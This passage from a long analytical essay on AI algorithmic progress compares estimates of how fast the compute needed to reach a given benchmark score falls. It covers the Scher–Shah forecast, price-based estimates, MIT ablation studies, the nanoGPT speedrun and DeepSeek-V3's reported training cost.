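Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high result. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median did not change, and Shah accepted that the objection was wrong. Shah still thought the method was unreliable because its results vary widely and depend on choices that shouldn't matter much.

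Shah also argued that newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at popular benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make newer models look more capable than they are, and so exaggerate the saving. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tested for a similar effect by comparing models' capability on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish with their capability on benchmarks those developers ignore. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. At their average k, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of compute. If that is typical, targeted training could exaggerate the total saving by about a factor of two, which is small compared with a fall of 16× every year.

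Shah's point about inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer, is stronger. Training compute used to be a good proxy for the whole cost of a capability, but reasoning models have made it less reliable. Scher replies that an answer usually costs little in absolute terms. In one study, AI agents developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, so it matters more to a malicious actor whether a model can do the job at all. That reply is fair for catastrophic misuse, but not for a company that uses a model all day.

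The choice of data causes problems too. The method uses the model with the least compute at each level, so it can easily select a model only because Epoch AI has underestimated its compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200× because of a couple of wrong entries. Scher also left out closed models without good compute estimates. OpenAI's o1, for instance, would have reached Grok 3's level earlier and probably with less compute, so including it would have made the measured fall less steep.

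Scher deliberately included distilled models, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones. This is reasonable for measuring catch-up progress, but it means the 16× and 60× figures include whatever followers gained from leaders' outputs.

### A forecast for September 2026

Scher also made a testable forecast based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025 and scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one-twentieth of that compute, and gave an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Although the two had argued at length about method, Shah's prediction was quite close, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about one-thirteenth of DeepSeek's compute, with a narrower interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

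Neither seems to have published a verdict since the deadline passed. The current index can't provide one because Artificial Analysis has replaced the tests. A score of 65 was much easier to reach on the 2025 version than on version 4.1, where the top closed model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored only 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). By early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had moved to version 4.2.

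Epoch AI's capability scale allows a rough check. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives that model a score of 144. Its *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page gives the same score to Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released on 25 February 2026. As the name indicates, Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The page doesn't list training compute, but if Alibaba used about as much as for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a similar number of active parameters, the compute required to reach that score fell fivefold in five months. That drop would already be within both forecasters' intervals, with seven months remaining.

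A model with 3 billion active parameters could use no more than about 10.6 trillion tokens to match Scher's central figure, and Alibaba's earlier model used several times that. It would exceed the upper end of Scher's interval only if it used more than 100 trillion. The interval was therefore probably right, though it was wide enough to include a fall of only twofold in required compute, and there is no good evidence yet on the central figure. The two models are also less alike than their scores suggest, since DeepSeek's made $1,034 in a long simulation of running a vending-machine business and Alibaba's made $463.

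Small models have improved further since then. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) notes that this 27-billion-parameter model came within one point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. But size is a poor guide to training compute. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that the earlier Qwen3.5 27B had matched a related model with 122 billion parameters. The larger model uses only 10 billion parameters for each token, so the smaller one needs 2.7 times as much compute per training token.

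### What falling prices add

Prices are public, but training compute often isn't. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used old copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages to reconstruct model prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They combined these prices with the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark to get the cost of the whole test. This is a better measure than the price per token, because a reasoning model can have a low price per token but use so many tokens that the test is expensive.

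They then fitted a regression that explains the logarithm of this cost by the model's score and the date:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a benchmark separates models poorly. β₂ measures how the cost of a fixed score changes over time. Among models with the best combination of score and price, that cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, had 138 price points from 93 models, but the software test had only 21 from 19 models, so its result is much less certain.

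Part of this fall comes from cheaper chips, and sellers may also have cut their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company with suitable hardware can offer, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3× a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation.

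The rate of decline varies widely around the average. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. A capability can therefore become cheap soon after it appears. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned at greater length.

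The 3× from prices looks like support for the 3× from pre-training, but the two figures measure different things. The cost of using a model depends on its active parameters and the length of its answers. The cost of training depends on its active parameters and the amount of training data. Suppose a developer matches an older model with a third of the active parameters, and the price falls to a third:

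- If it also uses a third of the training data, training compute falls ninefold.
- If it uses the same amount of data, training compute falls threefold.
- If it uses three times as much data, training compute doesn't fall at all.

In all three cases, buyers see the same price. Developers can also lower prices by using better software to run models, which has no effect on training. Between the two Qwen models, training and running costs moved in opposite directions. A 3× fall in price is therefore compatible with almost any fall in training compute, from none to well above 3×.

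Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks how much AI research labour a fixed stock of chips could supply, which depends on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. A follower that has to train its own model needs to know how fast the compute required for training falls.

### Why the estimates run from 3× to 60×

| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall | Months to close a tenfold compute gap, flat budget |
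|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 52 |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 28 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Algorithmic quality of the most capable models | 6× (1–50×) | 15 |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× | 10 |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 57× | 7 |

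*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving, equivalent to about 2.8× a year, with the 3× a year estimated from prices and Amodei's guess of 4× a year. The three rates are similar, but that is weak evidence for a rate of 3× to 4×, because the first covers pre-training, the second covers running costs and the third is an informal estimate.

Post-training probably explains much of the difference between the low and high figures. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on science and mathematics tests. Over the roughly two years that Scher studied, that is about 3× a year, which multiplied by 3× a year for pre-training gives about 10× a year. This arithmetic is rough, and the 2023–2025 rate may not last because such a jump may not recur.

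Some of the remaining difference is real, because Scher measured catch-up progress, while the sixfold estimate is closer to frontier progress, which can be slower. The rest is probably error, much of it upward, because selecting the models that used the least compute also selects those whose compute was most underestimated.

Ho's own best guess, in the same Epoch AI article, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. No later study has settled the matter. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, contains no newer overall estimate, and in October 2026 Tadepalli still found that sources differed by an order of magnitude.

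For matching an existing benchmark score, a 10× to 20× yearly fall in required compute fits the evidence better than 3× or 60×. Even Shah, who doubted Scher's method, thought 3× was too low for catch-up and forecast a thirteenfold fall. At 10× to 20×, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a flat budget needs 9 to 12 months to match the leader's score, plus any delay in learning the methods. Across Ho's full interval, the wait ranges from 7 months to more than three years.

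Better methods may not explain all of the improvement. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that differences in design can explain so large a factor, and thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models. Followers can copy a published network design, but they have to collect training data themselves, buy it, or generate it with someone else's model.

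## Experiments that isolate individual innovations

Regressions can show that the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen, but not which methods caused the fall. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (released in November 2025 and since revised), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments to find which innovations account for the 22,000-fold saving that the eight-month halving trend implies for 2012 to 2023.

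### Removing one method at a time

An ablation experiment starts with a complete modern model design. Researchers swap one part for its older version, retrain the model, and compare how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss. If the version with the old part needs 1.44 times as much compute, the new part has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44.

Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. Their target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. They tried at least three learning rates (which control how much the parameters change at each step) for each version, because a rate that suits one design can work poorly for another.

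| Part of the model or training | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales the numbers passing through it | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, the rule for changing parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| How the network represents word order | Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| Activation function inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
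| Rescaling formula | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root or linear | Cosine | under 1.05× |

Every gain is below 2×, and the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate ones. When Gundlach and colleagues put four of the old parts back at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate results gives 3.55 times. For all the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, the measured gain was 7.9× and the product was 21.7×. They attribute the difference to parts of the same era working better together. Testing an old part in a modern model therefore exaggerates how much that part has improved, just as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Multiplying the gains reported in a series of papers will overestimate the total in the same way.

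Some methods are hard to test in such a small model, so the group took estimates from other papers: at most 2× for mixture of experts, about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and at most 3× for better data. With these included, the total is about 76×, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

The group's answer is that a few innovations save far more in large runs than in small ones. To test this, they trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. They fitted each family with the formula

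loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach 4.4, it needs 29 times as much. A transformer with the older parts had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those smaller improvements save a roughly constant proportion at every size the group tested.

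The second scale-dependent innovation is a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the model and the data should grow at about the same rate. The older advice was nearly right for small runs but wasted more compute as runs grew. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² (the paper's figure for a typical notable model in 2023) and about 18 at 10²⁴.

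At the 2023 scale, the group's extrapolation gives

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors make up 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, the natural way to divide gains that multiply. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the group suggests that better data and many small innovations could account for the rest.

### How one innovation can look like yearly progress

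Suppose a developer adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes only its compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models. By the group's calculation, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM then grows about 63% a year, reaching 30 times its initial size after seven years. Someone who measures efficiency against LSTMs would report rapid, steady algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm has not changed since 2018 and a comparison with an ordinary transformer would show no progress.

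The eight-month halving may still be real. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's article *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the regression behind it can in principle separate the effect of date from that of compute, though only noisily. But the regression assumes that all designs have the same scaling exponents, which the LSTM experiments contradict.

### What this means for large and small followers

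Very small developers gain much less from new algorithms than the industry trend suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ operations, about a decade of algorithmic progress improved efficiency by only 20×, less than the 32× they expect from ten years of better chips.

A follower that trains with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations gets most of the transformer's benefit. DeepSeek, one of the main open-weight developers, used about 10²⁵ operations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so it is about half as large at DeepSeek's scale as at OpenAI's. A developer with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations, would get less than a fiftieth of DeepSeek's advantage.

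Even the missing half may not matter for catching up. When a follower uses a newer method to match a leader's old model, it gets the saving that applies at that model's level, as long as it has enough compute for what remains. But the two large innovations date from 2017 and 2022, and both are public. Serious followers already use them, so neither can help close today's gap.

Followers may have more trouble than leaders finding the next scale-dependent innovation. Such a method can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test, so a developer without much compute for experiments might discard it. But a follower who learns of the result from someone else can skip the search.

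In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances. They found that rotary encoding and layer normalisation help even small models, and concluded that further discoveries of this kind could bring progress where hardware controls limit compute. However, the gains they measured were only about 1.7×. The MIT experiments make such progress look even less promising, since all the scale-independent changes the group tested came to less than 10× in total. The two groups agree more closely on the transformer. Sanderson and colleagues estimated its gain at 20× to 50× at about 10¹⁹ operations, and the MIT group estimated 77× for 2017 budgets.

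### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest model in these experiments had about 30 million parameters. Training it on 40 tokens per parameter took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted lines to runs about 60,000 times larger. DeepSeek's scale is nearly a thousand times larger still. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the exponents. If the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360× would become 485× or 35,860×, even if the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations stayed the same. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, gave a total of 6,930×. The revision barely changed the scale-dependent share, from close to 90% to 88%, so that share is probably more reliable than the total.

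The LSTM baseline is another weak point. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and the group acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap. All the models also read only 128 tokens at a time, about a short paragraph, so the experiments provide little evidence about methods that mainly help with long texts. The finding that transformers scale better than LSTMs is fairly safe, because an earlier study of speech models found the same, but the multipliers at 10²⁴ operations and above are guesses.

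### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes builds on these experiments to argue that "algorithmic progress" combines several things that behave differently. Byrnes says they have no experience training language models, and heavily revised the article after comments from people who have studied the subject more closely.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
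|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimisers | The transformer, then under 10× since 2018 |
| Long-context methods | Compressing what a model stores about earlier text | Very important, but no figure |
| Hardware-specific optimisation | Faster attention code, lower-precision arithmetic | Up to 20× over a careless first version, then a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Large, but no figure |
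| Changes that aren't efficiency | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as a saving |

The estimate for the core algorithm combines a gain of about 3× from mixture of experts, less than 1.5× from the smaller changes that the MIT group tested, and 2× from tricks the group didn't test. Together, these amount to only about 30% a year since 2018. Hardware-specific optimisation can save a lot at first, but the savings can't keep growing exponentially, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't take up less than one bit.

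Byrnes also objects to Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about 4× a year. That would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, far more than the core algorithm could supply. Byrnes suspects double-counting. Suppose Anthropic keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more, and the figure drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get the figure back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But the new chips are already counted in full under "more compute", so multiplying the two counts the same improvement twice.

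Commenters replied that Amodei's figure was for the present, not for all seven years, and that many people include data in such multipliers. Byrnes accepted the first point in part, but doubted that progress is much faster now than in 2020, when more easy improvements were left. Amodei describes new hardware as among the things that lower the cost of a given result, so his 4× is probably a broad guess about cost. Multiplying it by a separate trend for cheaper chips counts the hardware gains twice, as does using it as g in the delay formula for a follower whose budget is already growing because of cheaper chips.

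Other comments challenged the breakdown itself. One gave figures for the share of their chips' capacity that developers use: 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips in 2024. These figures differ by less than a factor of two, so optimisation can't have saved 20× in practice. Byrnes agreed that much of the optimisation work only prevents losses as clusters grow.

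The same commenter listed more than a dozen methods in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that the MIT group hadn't tested, including Muon, a new optimiser the commenter thought was worth about 2× by itself. A member of the MIT group replied that these methods fall outside the paper's period, which ends in mid-2023. That is a fair defence, but the ablations probably understate what followers have gained from recent methods.

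In a third objection, a commenter argued that reinforcement learning and training to reason do count as efficiency, because they let a small model match a much larger one trained without them. Byrnes is right to leave them out for Epoch AI's older estimate, which used text prediction. But they do count toward catch-up progress, as the commenter argued, because buyers and governments judge a follower's model by what it can do.

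Good methods or good data may not reach every developer quickly. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, achieved the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute that Cerebras-GPT and Pythia needed in 2023. A commenter took this as evidence of better algorithms, but Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Under either explanation, two later developers had failed to match the efficiency of a leading developer's two-year-old model.

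### Rebuilding GPT-2 for $73

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, a small public program for training language models. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he compares its training cost with GPT-2's. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026, nanochat took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of about $73, to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

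Byrnes suggests that the 600 might divide as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithm) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600

Only the total is a measurement. The factor of 6 follows from a trend of about 30% more computing per dollar each year, and Byrnes chose the other three factors as plausible values that fit the total. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a separate estimate for an earlier GPT-2 replication, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. It attributes about 10× to hardware, 3× to better data and more efficient use of it, and 2.25× to keeping the chips busier. Prices and the details of GPT-2's training are so uncertain that Gundlach thinks the last factor could be negligible or quite large.

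In Byrnes's version, the core algorithm accounts for a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale, and data accounts for a third. Part of the data effect comes from repetition, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same collection about ten times over, while the later replications mostly used each text once. Gundlach estimates that better data quality, with the amount of data held fixed, gave a gain of 2× to 4×. At this scale any follower can get these gains, because the improved dataset, FineWeb-Edu, is public. The expert-written data that leading developers buy for their newest models is not.

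The cost has continued to fall. nanochat's leaderboard shows a time of 2.76 hours by 5 February 2026. RepoPilot, a service that summarises software projects, lists 1.65 hours on 14 March, after a switch to another dataset and some automated experiments. At the same hourly price, the 1.65-hour run would cost about $40.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition that holds the data fixed. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup over 77 records. METR (2026) sorted the records by the source of their ideas. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7×, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3.0×, and new inventions gave 1.6×. Most of the gain therefore came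 from applying other people's published work, which is how an efficient follower would be expected to progress.

Over those 22 months, the improvement was more than sixfold a year. But the early records came mainly from updating an old design with years of existing research, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the whole period since 2019 and gets 1.6× a year, or about 2.2× after allowing for better data. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a flat budget would need about five years to catch up at the lower rate, or three at the higher one. Better pre-training at this scale can't explain a lag as short as a few months. Followers must also be gaining from post-training, larger budgets, methods that work better at scale, or the leaders' own outputs.

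Some speedrun methods work in much larger models. Muon, the optimiser on the commenter's list, first appeared in the third record, and METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Other methods are useful only at one size. Methods developed elsewhere can also fail in the speedrun. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) reports that most of the couple of dozen changes they tried, many of them from recent papers, made the run worse. For example, several new optimisers need more than 1,500 training steps to warm up, and the whole run had about 1,440. They might still help in a longer run, but the speedrun is too short to test that.

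On 28 October 2026, Herman Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes how the program builds a table from 37 billion tokens of text, showing which tokens usually follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from works such as *Moby-Dick*, its loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the gain comes from more ordinary repeated phrases, which are also easier to look up than to learn. The record is an advance in predicting text with little compute, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer could train a model to write software or solve mathematical problems with a sixth of the compute, because those tasks often require answers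 that are not in any table.

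## What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train, and what the figure leaves out

nanochat and the nanoGPT speedrun show how far the cost of small models has fallen, but followers compete with leaders at a scale roughly 100,000 times larger. The best-documented case at that scale is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024 and priced at $5.576 million. Many commentators compared this with the billions of dollars that US companies spend on AI. After DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. The $5.576 million is probably accurate as a final-run cost, but it is a small part of what DeepSeek spent to get there.

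### The calculation behind $5.576 million

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training V3 by counting the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and multiplying them by an assumed rental price of $2 each. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections between chips.

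| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". It also excludes salaries and everything else that isn't chip time.

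The rental price is the least certain part of the calculation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar chips, which would put the total between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. DatacenterDynamics also points out that DeepSeek did not rent its servers. The run used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks, and a rental price covers only that time. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* puts the cost of 50,000 comparable chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, so buying 2,048 of them would cost about $41 million. Rental prices are a fair way to compare training runs, but a new developer can't enter the field for $6 million unless it can rent a cluster.

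The number of operations gives an independent check on the hours. Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, so pre-training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, the training compute comes to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip. Epoch AI puts the H800's maximum speed at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used. DeepSeek therefore reached about 23% of the maximum speed, or about 17% if it had a faster version of the chip.

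If DeepSeek had understated the cost by reporting only half the hours it used, its utilisation would have been only 11% with the same model and data, which is hard to believe of such capable engineers. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and considers the reported hours high, if anything. This check can't rule out that DeepSeek used both more data and more hours than it reported, since, as Amodei notes, outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of training tokens. But doubling the tokens would only raise the cost to about $11 million.

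### How V3's methods save money

Only some of V3's methods reduce the amount of arithmetic in training. Others let the chips do it faster or make the finished model cheaper to run.

V3 is a fine-grained mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small experts, from which the router picks 8 for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Epoch AI calculates that the 256-expert groups hold 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses one thirty-second of those, about 20 billion, plus nearly all of the other parameters, for a total of 37 billion. Using many small experts instead of a few large ones gives the router more combinations, which lets the experts specialise more narrowly for the same amount of arithmetic. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256, but only 28 ways to choose 2 from 8.

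**Load balancing.** Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. The chips that store those experts then slow down the whole cluster while other chips sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. The usual remedy was to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text, because some tokens then go to unsuitable experts. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which is added to that expert's score when the router chooses where to send a token. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

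**Multi-head latent attention.** To write the next token, a transformer uses stored data about every earlier token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up much of the chips' memory. Multi-head latent attention keeps a compressed version and reconstructs the data it needs. Patel and colleagues estimate that this takes about 93% less memory than standard attention.

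This method mainly saves money when people use the model, so it helps explain V3's low prices more than the $5.576 million training cost. It also requires more arithmetic to look back at earlier text. According to Epoch AI, this arithmetic equals the rest of the model's arithmetic once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek's tests suggest that the method also improves the model's quality, though Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust them.

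**8-bit training.** Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers. The H800 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, and 8-bit numbers take half the memory. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks and scaled each block separately, so an unusually large number would affect only its own block. It also added up intermediate results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model out of the 8-bit format.

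During training, V3 uses **multi-token prediction** to learn more from each position in the text. It predicts the token after next as well as the next one. A small extra module makes the second prediction, and DeepSeek can discard this module after training.

**Overlapped communication.** The experts sit on different chips, so almost every token has to travel between chips at every such layer. Epoch AI estimated the traffic for a single leg of the journey, from the token's own chip to its experts:

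2 bytes × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

This leg alone would take more than 11 days over the cluster's ordinary network, which carries 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. The results also have to travel back, and the same traffic recurs when the computer works backwards through the model to adjust the parameters. Communication could easily have taken longer than the whole run did. DeepSeek reduced the delay by scheduling transfers while the chips were calculating. It also steered tokens towards experts on chips close to each other, which communicate over links about four times as fast.

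| Method | Main saving | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained experts | Arithmetic per token | DeepSeek's own refinement of an old idea, from earlier in 2024 |
| Load balancing by bonus | Idle chips and lost quality | Yes, DeepSeek developed it in 2024 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when the model is in use | DeepSeek introduced it in V2, in May 2024 |
| 8-bit training | Time per operation | No, but DeepSeek published a way to do it at very large scale |
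| Multi-token prediction | Training needed for a given quality | No, but DeepSeek used it at a larger scale |
| Overlapped communication | Time chips spend waiting | An old idea with a new schedule to suit V3 |

Patel and colleagues say that leading US laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. The *DeepSeek-V4* report cites research by others on multi-token prediction going back to 2020. DeepSeek therefore drew on others' work, but it also invented techniques of its own and had to pay for the research behind them. Patel and colleagues report that one of these, multi-head latent attention, took a team several months to develop.

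Some of these savings are also specific to DeepSeek's circumstances. The H800's fast links carry less than half as much data as the H100's, so careful scheduling helped DeepSeek more than it would help a US developer with better chips. For V4, DeepSeek kept the experts, the load balancing and multi-token prediction, but dropped the limit on how many servers a token's experts can span.

### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

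Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good comparison because it is also an open-weight model with published training hours. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train it, 11 times the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for V3. At $2 an hour, that would have cost about $62 million. V3 was still the better model, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes its improvement over Llama as substantial.

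Llama isn't a mixture of experts, so all 405 billion parameters are active for every one of its 15.6 trillion training tokens. The two runs compare as follows:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pre-training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11.5 |
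| Operations per GPU-hour (V3: pre-training only) | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 |

Surprisingly, DeepSeek got no more arithmetic out of each chip-hour than Meta did (last row), so the whole saving came from needing less arithmetic. The 8-bit training and clever scheduling still mattered, because they made up for the difficulty of training a mixture of experts over slower connections. Without them, V3 would have needed many more chip-hours for the same number of operations.

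Meta may also have used more compute than it needed, as critics of the 60× estimate argue. At the 10× to 20× a year that best fits the evidence on catch-up progress, the required compute should fall by a factor of about 3 in five months, not 11. The other explanation is that DeepSeek made exceptional progress. A comparison with Llama 3 70B suggests a smaller saving. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and performs significantly worse, and attributes this to V3's better design and perhaps better data.

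### SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's spending

The best-known challenge to the $5.576 million figure came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. At the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. They called the "$6M" headline wrong and compared it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

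They are right about the headline, but the smaller figure is the cost of a single run, while the larger ones include the cost of equipping and running a company. Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100 generation, and training V3 used 2,048 of them for eight weeks. If all 50,000 had been available for a year, V3 would have used about 0.6% of their time. DeepSeek could use the rest for experiments, other models and answering customers' questions, and could use the same servers for its next model.

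The estimate is also uncertain in several ways:

- DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded and financed it. High-Flyer uses some of them for trading, so only part of the $1.6 billion is spending on AI models.
- The 50,000 chips are of mixed quality. About 10,000 are H800s and 10,000 are H100s. Most of the others appear to be H20s, a weaker version that Amodei describes as less efficient for training.
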